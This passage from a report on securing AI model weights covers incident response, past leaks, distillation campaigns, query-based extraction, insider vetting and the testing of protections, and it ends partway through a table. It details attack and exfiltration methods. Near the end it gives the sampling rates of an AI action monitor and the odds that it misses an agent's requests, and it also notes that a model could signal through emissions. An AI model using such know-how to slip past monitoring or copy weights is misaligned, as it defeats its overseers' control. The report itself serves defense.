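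1. **Suspend the reader.** The weight store refuses further pieces of the file, and the key service refuses further keys. Both must check a list of suspended identities, because a job's certificate may remain valid for up to an hour. This step has no effect on a machine that has already loaded the weights.
2. **Close the exit.** The company cuts all outbound traffic from the affected enclave or site. The thief may still control the servers but can no longer send anything over the network.
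3. **Preserve the evidence.** Investigators copy the servers' memory, which may contain the only trace of the attacker's program. On a server with eight accelerators, that copy can include about 1.5 TB of weights. It therefore needs the same protection as the weight store, and the company shouldn't send it to an outside investigator.
4. **Wipe and rebuild.** Staff erase the servers, reinstall signed software and issue new keys.

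Some hardware should erase its sensitive data as its first response to an attack. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an accelerator may do this when it detects physical tampering. That makes sense when the attacker has the chip and there is no network connection to cut.

The first two steps should be automatic when the evidence is strong. In a partner's cloud, the company can refuse to issue new keys but can't disconnect the servers itself. The contract has to specify who at the partner will disconnect them, at any hour, and how quickly.

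Revoking access applies to model weights with some changes, because withdrawing permission to read the file doesn't affect copies already in memory. Defenders can also revoke access before any theft, as in the SL5 draft's insider threat program, which suspends a person's access when warning signs appear.

Restricting login, which blocks an account after repeated failures, also applies to protecting model weights. The company should block the machine making the attempts rather than the job's name. All 2,000 copies of the model share that name, so an attacker could lock them all out by repeatedly failing to log in as "inference, model 7". Informing actors, which means alerting those who must respond to an attack, also applies if the response team can communicate without relying on the company's normal accounts. Otherwise, an attacker who can read the staff chat will learn of each countermeasure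 in advance.

### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm goes off during a training run on 20,000 accelerators that cost $3 an hour each. Staff shut the cluster down, investigate for four hours and spend an hour restarting it. The run also loses the half hour of work since its last checkpoint. At $60,000 an hour, the false alarm costs $330,000. With two such alarms a day, the cluster would lose 11 of every 24 hours.

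One such stop is still cheap compared with a theft. If losing the model would cost the company $1 billion and the shutdown would certainly prevent it, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1 in 3,000. These figures are illustrative, and the loss from a theft is much harder to estimate than the cost of idle chips. The calculation also leaves out the risk that, after fifty false alarms, staff may be tempted to switch the alarm off.

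It is better to make the first response less disruptive. A training run inside an enclave rarely needs to send anything out, so the company can block outbound traffic and let the run continue while staff investigate. It then loses little beyond the ability to monitor the run's progress from outside. This works only if the company has planned to keep checkpoints inside the enclave and has made sure the run doesn't stop when it can't reach an outside monitoring system.

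An inference site doesn't have this option, because its answers leave by the same route as stolen weights would. The company has to send customers to other sites. If it closes one of five equally busy sites, each of the others must take on 25% more work, so the company needs spare capacity or must turn some customers away. An attacker who learns how to trigger the alarm can use it to shut down sites, which is a reason to have people decide whether to close several at once.

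### What recovery can restore

A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen password. Changing a password works because the old one is useful only if the server accepts it, whereas a thief can run stolen weights without anyone's approval. If the company trains a replacement model, it pays for another training run, and the thief's copy still produces the same answers as before.

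The nearest equivalent to changing the password is to change the weights' values without changing what the model does. Some parts of a model depend only on the product of two grids of numbers. The company can change both grids and keep their product the same, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. If it does this regularly, pieces a thief takes at different times won't fit together.

Brown and colleagues tested this defense and found a way around it. They used standard matrix algebra to put the pieces into a common form, then got one recovered layer working inside another model after a few dozen training steps. Recovering a whole model this way looked much harder. But even a perfect version of the defense would only disrupt an unfinished theft, since a complete copy taken at one time works by itself.

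The restore tactic therefore helps the company recover service but not secrecy. To restore service, the company reloads the weights, checks them against the signed manifest and restarts the servers. *Security Tactics*, the 2003 version of the catalogue, advises taking special care to keep spare copies of administrative data such as passwords and access lists. For weights, that includes the key service's policy and the list of approved programs, because an attacker who has added one entry to either can regain access after the cleanup. The catalogue has no tactic for restoring secrecy, and no known technique could do it.

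Keeping an audit trail is also useful for protecting model weights, because it lets the company work out which version the thief took, how much of it, and through which account. RAND's requirements for the trail become stricter with each level. At SL1 the company must log which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2 nobody must be able to edit past entries, and at SL4 hardware must enforce this, for example with a link that carries data only one way, into a separate network.

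If the example service logs every 1 GB piece that every job reads, it makes 4 million entries a day. At 200 bytes each, they fill about 290 GB a year, which is small enough for the company to keep them for as long as a theft might go unnoticed. The log records which identity read the file, but not whether an intruder was using that identity.

Nonrepudiation also applies to model weights, and it matters most when the company gives a copy to someone else. A partner that signs a receipt for a particular file can't later deny having received it.

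### Three leaks

In October 2022, an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images. Its image models, which were customized versions of the openly published Stable Diffusion, soon appeared online. The company disclosed the breach but could not withdraw the files. Hobbyists fine-tuned the models and merged their weights with those of other models, so parts of them survived in files with different names.

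Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

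In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and said it was a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. He suggested that the poster credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. Other users had already downloaded it and went on to build new versions.

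Only NovelAI had a break-in, so an alarm on Meta's or Mistral's own network would have had nothing to detect. The companies responded quite differently, and none recovered its copies.

There appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights since Miqu. Some later incidents sound similar but involved other material. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of its Mythos model in a publicly searchable data store, which exposed a description of the model but not its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September warning that six Chinese companies had used the outputs of American models to copy their abilities.

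The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The three leaks are known because someone put the files online, but a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Partial substitutes for secrecy

A fingerprint can help a company prove that a model is its own and find out which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message, long enough to record the time and the data center, in tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the whole message.

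The tests covered one layer and did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A thief with two differently marked copies could compare them to locate the marks. Each marked copy also needs its own signed manifest.

The company needs the suspect weights to read such a mark. If the thief offers only the model's answers, the company can look for a behavioral fingerprint, such as an odd reply it trained the model to give to a secret phrase. Neither method helps if the thief uses the model privately, which may be more likely when the thief is a state. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price.

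Legal action has the same limit. A court can order a business to stop selling a stolen model, and a fingerprint would be useful evidence. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and a lawsuit won't reach anonymous downloaders or a foreign intelligence agency.

The commercial loss from a theft shrinks over time. If a model keeps its lead for 18 months and the thief needs 12 to copy it, only six months of that lead remain by the time the thief finishes. Mistral could be relaxed about the Miqu leak partly because it had moved on to better models. The danger from misuse doesn't fade in the same way, and the thief can keep improving the stolen model.

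Detecting a theft is useful even after the thief has copied all the weights. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use its own copy to look for the same flaws and warn the affected developers before the thief exploits them. To do this in time, the company needs to learn of the theft within days instead of months and have an audit trail that shows which model was stolen.

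## Theft routes outside the software architecture

Meta and Mistral could not have used any tactic in the catalogue to determine which outsiders to trust with a copy of their weights. A thief can also bypass the software that an architect designs by copying a model's abilities from its answers, bribing an engineer, breaking into a data center, or tampering with a chip before the company buys it.

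### RAND's list of attacks and the tactic catalogue

RAND groups 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Each vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and attackers have already used the great majority of them against real systems. The table compares each category with the tactic catalogue. A tactic counts as covering a method only if it can stop the method from working, not just limit the damage.

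| RAND's category | Methods | Does a tactic cover it? | Closest tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting software flaws, from known ones with a fix to a large stock that nobody else knows about | Partly | Validate input, detect intrusion |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering, password cracking, exposed credentials, expanding existing access | Yes | Authenticate actors, authorize actors, restrict login, change credential settings |
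| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or login methods, deliberate backdoors, coding errors, stolen secrets | Partly | Validate input, change credential settings |
| Bypassing the main defenses | Configuration mistakes, less secure copies, less secure ways to log in | Partly | Limit access, limit exposure |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine learning software, tampered components, prompts that run code, model extraction, distillation | Partly | Validate input, verify message integrity, limit exposure |
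| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks, side channels, wiretaps | Partly | Encrypt data, separate entities |
| Physical access | Seven methods, from planting a small device to a military takeover | No | Encrypt data |
| Supply chain | Purchased equipment and services, outside code, vendors who hold information | Partly | Verify message integrity, authorize actors |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the organization, access that the organization approved | No | Authorize actors, audit |

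Validating input blocks some attacks on flawed software. The catalogue has no tactic for installing updates, and updates don't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows. Attacks on the access control system are hard to classify because that system is itself made of tactics. If the login software contains a backdoor, choosing the right tactic gives the architect no protection. Renewing credentials at least locks out someone who has stolen an old credential.

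An architect can close a weak login route or delete a spare copy only after finding it, and no tactic checks the configuration for mistakes like the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Encryption protects against wiretaps but not against signals that leak from the equipment. A supplier's signature shows only that nobody has altered a program since the supplier signed it, so it offers no protection if the supplier is the attacker.

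Encryption also makes a stolen disk useless, and authorization limits what a bribed engineer can read. But neither prevents break-ins or bribery, so the twelve methods in the physical and human categories count as uncovered.

RAND's experts mostly agreed on the feasibility of attacks in the first four categories, which cover ordinary hacking. They also agreed, mainly, that nobody knows how feasible the AI-specific attacks are. Their answers varied most on the last four categories, where the catalogue is also least useful. Public evidence won't settle these disagreements soon, because many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

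### Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Developers often use distillation on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company can also use it to copy someone else's model. The company sends that model (the teacher) many tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student has different weights but gains some of the teacher's skills.

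The tactics that protect the weight store can all work perfectly and still not prevent theft through model queries. Each request comes from an account with permission to query the model and travels over an encrypted connection, and the weights never leave the chips.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies often connect through "transfer stations", resellers that hide the user's identity and country.

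Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, gives figures for five companies. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
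| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals include only the exchanges that Anthropic noticed and could attribute, so the true numbers may be higher. They also don't measure how much ability the companies copied. Zhipu, for example, used many of its requests to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a student model.

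Even the largest campaign is hard to spot by volume. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of 4 bytes, Alibaba's 151 million answers would total about 0.6 TB. The large public service in the earlier example sends 92 TB in three months, so the campaign would make up less than 1% of its traffic. An outbound limit can't help, because the service's purpose is to send answers.

Individual accounts don't stand out much either. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds. A customer's programming agent could easily send requests at that rate. Authentication establishes which account sent a request, but the company needs to know that thousands of accounts belong to one organization.

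Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. This is slow when the organization is well prepared. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. SenseTime bought some of its material from vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, so Anthropic had no SenseTime account to ban for those conversations.

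The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for unusual patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full usage allowance, and sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training another model. This could harm honest customers. If a service with a million customers wrongly suspects 0.1% of them, 1,000 people get worse answers without knowing why.

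Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although some of the companies found ways to recover the full text. Restricting who can use a model seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. But a company that sells to everyone can't restrict access to its main product this way, and a distiller can switch to a competitor's model. Zhipu gave up on copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to another US company's model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards.

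The verdict for distillation is "missing" because every available defense only makes copying slower or more expensive. None can stop customers from training a model on the answers while still letting them use those answers.

### Recovering actual weights through queries

RAND lists model extraction separately from distillation because the attacker recovers some of the model's own numbers. The best-known demonstration is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and co-authors recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface. This layer is a grid of weights, W, which turns an internal list of h numbers, x, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

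scores = W × x

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model's hidden dimension, h, is 10,000. Each query then produces 100,000 scores, but only 10,000 numbers determine them. After the attacker has collected about 10,000 lists of scores, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The attacker learns h from the number of lists it takes to reach this point. The attacker can also use the lists to recover W, the final layer's weight matrix, but not uniquely, because different matrices combined with different hidden states can produce the same scores, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24.

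In the example model, this layer would contain a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. The attack also depends on an interface that reveals information about the scores. Returning only text makes the attack much harder, so the tactic of limiting exposure works reasonably well against it. Distillation has no similar fix because it requires only the text.

### Staff with legitimate access

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), according to its access to protected models and critical security systems. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers weight custodians. The obligations and checks increase with each level:

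| Level | What the employee agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs | Disclosure form and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and following two-person approval rules | Also interviews with the employee and with references |
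| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, but it can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a top-priority state operation.

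Employment law also makes it harder to vet job candidates for foreign influence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law on background investigations by outside firms. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a US Senate committee that these rules can prevent such checks, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

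Government help could change some of this. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists help with vetting as one option. The government could withhold the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation, in which case the company would have to decide about someone's job on evidence it couldn't examine.

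Excluding all foreign staff would be simpler but very damaging. Just Security cites a 2023 count in which around 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The article recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or financial ties there, and reserving the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

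Export rules can force a company to restrict access less selectively. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

### The Linwei Ding case

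Good vetting at hiring may miss an employee who decides to steal only later. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models, and some allegedly contained chip designs.

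Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The police arrested him in March 2024.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade secret counts stand. On September 1, he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer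 sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on the company he founded in China, an investment firm, two of the firm's funds, and a partnership that one of the funds owns.

Ding took documents, so defenses that rely on the size of the weights would not have stopped him. At 5 kilobytes of text per page, 2,000 pages come to 10 megabytes, which would pass through the 63 kbit/s cap from the earlier example in about 21 minutes. The draft's SenL-3 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs address his situation more directly, but they depend on the employee reporting honestly or the company noticing that he hasn't.

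### Entering the building

Some attacks require only a few minutes of physical access to a server. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments also required physical access to the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues base the SL5 draft's Red Zones on ICD 705, the US directive on rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The SL5 hardware and every place from which people use it must be in a Red Zone. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, where they authenticate and sensors check that nobody is following them in. Outer layers such as fences and guarded lobbies can help the company notice an intruder sooner.

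Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems the right one for weights. Even five minutes is long, because an intruder who connects a drive directly to a server bypasses the outbound limit. If the intruder can get the weights in readable form, five minutes at 10 gigabits per second is enough to copy 375 GB, three quarters of the 4-bit version. Fifteen minutes is enough to copy all of it twice.

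The draft's entry rule may cause trouble in offices. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone not at SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. If 200 researchers work on the SL5 network every day, the company has to escort them constantly or raise them all to SenL-5, the custodians' level. With the 1% yearly risk from the earlier example, the chance that an attacker controls at least two people at that level rises from 0.4% with 10 people to 60% with 200. The company can avoid most of this increase by separating permission to enter from permission to approve operations on weights.

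Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve the building. Either may find it hard to refuse if the company has spent heavily on a new data center.

### Signals that leak from equipment

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and causes small changes in the current on its power lines. An attacker with a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to use these to reconstruct some of the data inside. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and its countermeasures. In a Red Zone, the countermeasures include shielding against radio waves, filtering the power supply and banning wireless devices.

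Racks that process protected models in a weight enclave need their own shielding as well. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Decibels measure the weakening on a logarithmic scale:

dB = 10 × log₁₀(power before ÷ power after)

Attenuation of 100 dB lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Because signal power falls with the square of the distance, a receiver has to be 100,000 times closer to pick up the same signal. Equipment that an attacker could have read from a kilometer away would be readable only within about a centimeter, although the rule is approximate at such short distances.

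The size of the weights also makes them hard to steal through emissions. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking the 4-bit version would take 127 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Shielding therefore protects keys and text far more than the weight file. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might be able to vary the emissions to send messages.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible side-channel attacks are. A company that waits for them to agree before it installs shielding may have to add it to a finished building, which is much harder than including it in the design.

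### Altered chips, firmware and components

Hardware can be compromised before a company receives it. An attacker might alter the chip's design, replace its firmware, or swap a component during shipping. A signature check or careful inspection may reveal the last two changes. But if the attacker works inside the chip maker, the altered firmware can carry a genuine signature, and the attestation report will look correct.

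Thiergart and colleagues require companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the chip keeps the host out of its memory, produces valid attestation reports and rejects unsigned code. How well sampling works depends on how many chips the attacker has altered. If 10 of the example service's 22,000 accelerators are altered, a random 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the company would have to test about 5,700. If the flaw is in the design, every chip has it, and testing one could be enough if the test can detect the flaw. The tests would miss a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

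The draft also recommends buying critical components from different suppliers where the market allows. This works for paired network encryptors, because an attacker has to defeat both. But accelerators work side by side, so a flaw in either supplier's chips can expose weights. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 10%. Using two accelerator suppliers protects a company against shortages and sabotage that stops one type of chip, but it can make theft easier.

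Suppliers must also impose the security requirements on their own subcontractors, and the company has to examine suppliers up to four or five steps back in the supply chain. People who develop critical hardware go through screening too. If no supplier is trustworthy enough, the company can have the component made to its own design. That may be realistic for a simple device that counts outgoing data, but few companies could design their own frontier accelerator.

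The tactic of verifying message integrity can be adapted to firmware, but the accelerator itself has to check the signatures. The tactics do not cover hardware that was already malicious when manufactured.

### Knowledge of how to build the model

A competitor that learns how a company trains its models can build its own without taking any weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. They identified 44 attack vectors against these insights and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker.

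Insights can greatly reduce the computing power a competitor needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years brings three halvings, so a competitor two years behind who obtained all the missing insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

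Research ideas are much harder to contain than a file of weights. Researchers can use weights without reading them, but they have to understand a method to improve it. The same idea may appear in code, design documents and chat messages, and dozens of people may remember it. It can fit in one sentence, so a conversation at a conference or a glance at a screen is enough to leak it. Nobody can log who remembers an idea or revoke it when an employee leaves. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

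The main remedy proposed for insider leaks is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what their job requires. Suppose each researcher has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking what they know. If 1,000 researchers know the whole training method, a leak of it within a year is practically certain. If only 20 do, the chance is about 18%. The other 980 can still leak the parts they know, some of which may be valuable on their own.

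Limiting exposure is the closest architectural tactic, but applying it to people changes how they work. When research is split into compartments, a researcher may spend months on a problem that a colleague in another compartment has already solved. At ISL4 and ISL5, the measures include isolated, shielded facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more here than it does for weights, and think some measures may need government help.

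A company may reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it expects attackers to target the weights. Protecting the insights well but the weights poorly makes less sense, because a thief can work out some of the methods from the weights.

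## Assessing whether the protections work

A company can put every suitable tactic in place and still lose its weights because one tactic doesn't work. Most of the evidence on how tactics fail comes from open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and the record of past flaws.

### How tactics fail in ordinary software

In *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities*, Santos, Tarrit and colleagues (2019) examined the browser Chromium, the programming language PHP and the email program Thunderbird. They matched each program's published vulnerabilities to the tactics in its source code. They then spent six months analyzing 632 flaws that came from a tactic, along with the developers' fixes, and found 44 root causes. Improper checking of input was by far the most common type of flaw, and improper access control was also frequent. The tactics most affected were validating input,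 authorizing actors and limiting exposure.

One example is a website that checks a visitor's password correctly, then stores a "1" in the visitor's browser to record that the login succeeded. Visitors can edit what their browsers store, so an attacker can write the "1" and skip the password. The architect was right to choose authentication as a tactic, but the programmer implemented it insecurely by trusting data stored on the visitor's computer.

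All three programs mainly process input from untrusted sources, which partly explains why input checking comes first. An inference server does the same, but a weight store handles requests from a short list of known jobs, so it processes much less untrusted input. The study also relies on published flaws, and a public database is unlikely to record that a company never installed an alarm.

In the earlier catalogue of weaknesses by Santos and colleagues, the balance between tactics left out, badly chosen and badly built differs from one tactic to another:

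| Tactic | Left out | Badly chosen | Badly built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize actors | 16 | 6 | 38 |
| Validate input | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Encrypt data | 13 | 7 | 18 |
| Authenticate actors | 2 | 15 | 12 |
| All others | 10 | 8 | 40 |

An assessor can use these figures to decide what to check first. For authentication, the first check is whether the method suits the purpose, for input checking it is whether the code works, and for encryption it is whether any places lack it. The sorting involved some judgment, as four people classified the 727 candidate entries independently and disagreed about 84.

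This catalogue of weaknesses has no entries for several tactics, including detecting intrusion, separating entities and revoking access. Weight security depends heavily on these three, so a company that uses the catalogue as its only checklist will overlook a leaky network boundary or intrusion alerts that nobody responds to.

### The same failures around a weight file

Suppose the example company encrypts the 2 TB file in its weight store and at every inference site, but a conversion server between them rounds the weights to 4 bits and leaves the 0.5 TB result unencrypted in a temporary folder. The architect has left out a tactic at this step. Testing the store won't reveal the omission, because the store works correctly. To find it, someone has to follow the file from machine to machine and check what protects it on each one.

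Suppose the store treats every request from an inference site's network addresses as a request from an inference job. Santos and colleagues give trust in network addresses as an example of a badly chosen tactic, because attackers can forge them. An attacker who takes over any other machine at the site doesn't need to forge one. The programmers may have implemented the address check correctly, so the assessor has to test whether the specification itself would stop an attacker, not just whether the check meets it.

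A tactic can be implemented badly. For example, a store might check the signature on a job's certificate but ignore the expiry date, so certificates meant to last one hour work forever. Daily use doesn't reveal the fault, because legitimate jobs renew their certificates on time. To find it, a tester must present an expired certificate along with its private key.

### Checking the design and the settings

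An assessment should start with the design, because there is little point in testing a tactic that would not stop the attacker even if it worked as designed. The assessor has to consider every tactic for each of the six kinds of place that hold copies of the weights, more than a hundred combinations in all. Many need only a short answer, such as "nobody logs in to this machine". For each of the rest, the assessor writes down the attacker, the required response and the figure that counts as a pass, as in the scenario of the engineer paid by a competitor.

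The next step is to compare the settings on the running machines with the design. Software can do most of this every day, but it needs to check exceptions as well as rules, because a firewall may have the correct policy plus a temporary exception left over from last year.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from the vendors that collect human feedback on its models between May 2025 and April 2026, The Next Web reported. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that this traffic came from roughly 50,000 people, and that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse in the transcripts Anthropic still had.

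thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a similar admission. The company had set up filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, but had configured them wrongly, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

Neither failure involved model weights, but both could happen to a weight store. An absence of alarms can mean that a protection is switched off or that nobody has attacked. The assessor should therefore test each protection with something it ought to stop, such as a read request from an account without permission, and check that the attempt is refused and logged.

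### Trying to take a harmless file

After checking the settings, the assessor tries to steal a file, which can be a decoy made of 2 TB of random bytes and kept in the weight store with the same permissions and labels as the real weights. The assessor gets an ordinary engineer's account. One person outside the response team knows about the test, in case a real attack starts at the same time.

The tester should copy the file at several speeds. A fast copy tests the automatic cutoff, while a slow one tests whether anybody looks at totals over weeks. Copying the whole file at one 1 GB piece an hour would take 83 days, but the tester can take just 50 pieces and see whether the count appears in any report that staff read.

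Outbound limits need a separate test that measures how much capacity is left unused while normal traffic is running. The service that sends 100,000 tokens a second averages 3.2 Mbit/s, but the company may set the cap at 12.8 Mbit/s to cope with busy hours. A thief who fills the unused 9.6 Mbit/s can take the 4-bit version in under five days, compared with 14.5 days at the average rate.

One clean result proves little. If the store stops n test transfers out of n, the highest failure rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is

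1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A protection that passes 30 tests without a failure could still fail almost 10% of the time, and it takes about 300 straight passes to lower that upper limit to 1%. Automated tests can reach 300 in a few weeks. These figures apply only to repeated attempts of the same kind, though, and a real thief will look for a method that the tests didn't include.

### Measuring the response

The running scenario allows less than 20 GB to escape. Suppose a test shows that the store takes nine seconds to detect the transfer and four more to stop it. At 10 gigabits per second, about 16 GB escapes, which is within the limit. A year later, the company upgrades the link to 25 gigabits per second. About 41 GB now escapes in the same thirteen seconds, so the store fails even though nobody has changed it. The network team may not know that the test exists.

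People need testing as well, preferably outside working hours, such as at night on a public holiday. Useful measurements include how long the custodians take to answer, whether they can reach the partner whose cloud holds a copy, and whether any of them restores the connection because a customer complains.

Response time should be measured from the attacker's first action. In the April 2026 API key case, Anthropic's 90 minutes began when it learned of the problem, which had already lasted for weeks. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made a similar complaint in a letter to the company about the models that broke into real systems during tests, arguing that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. That may be too harsh on systems the company has since changed, but the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months under the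 old ones.

### Recording what nobody tested

An assessment ends with a list of what it left out. For the example company, the list might say that the testers did not try to enter a building, run tests in partners' clouds, approach staff with bribes, examine chip firmware, or simulate an attack by someone who already had a custodian's account. Without that list, a manager who reads "all tests passed" may assume the tests covered an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

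The record should also state how much activity a monitor checks, because a detector's accuracy means little without that figure. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described an AI monitor that looks for harmful actions by Claude when staff use it for programming. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. However, for most employees the company guaranteed only that it would run on at least 10% of code edits and commands, although each check also covered the earlier steps of the task. By August, according to the blog commentary, the sampling rates for internal traffic ranged from 100% for some programming agents to 0.02% for the least closely monitored traffic. For certain requests in which a model uses tools, the rate was 0.2%. If an agent makes 100 such requests and the monitor samples each independently, the chance that it examines at least one is 18%.

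### Anthropic's ten controls

Few companies publish enough about their weight protections for outsiders to attempt any of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest public accounts. It treats weight security partly as a defense against the company's own models, listing it among the measures that could block a misaligned model. The blog commentary gives the August list of ten controls, which matches the February list, where Anthropic described each control in a sentence or two. The third column below suggests a test for each control.

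| Control | Closest tactic | A test of it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Limit exposure | Send a dummy file at full speed from every kind of machine that holds weights |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Authorize actors, plus a rule the catalogue lacks | Have an administrator try to approve their own request |
| Only approved software on employees' devices | Authorize actors | Run a harmless new script inside an approved program |
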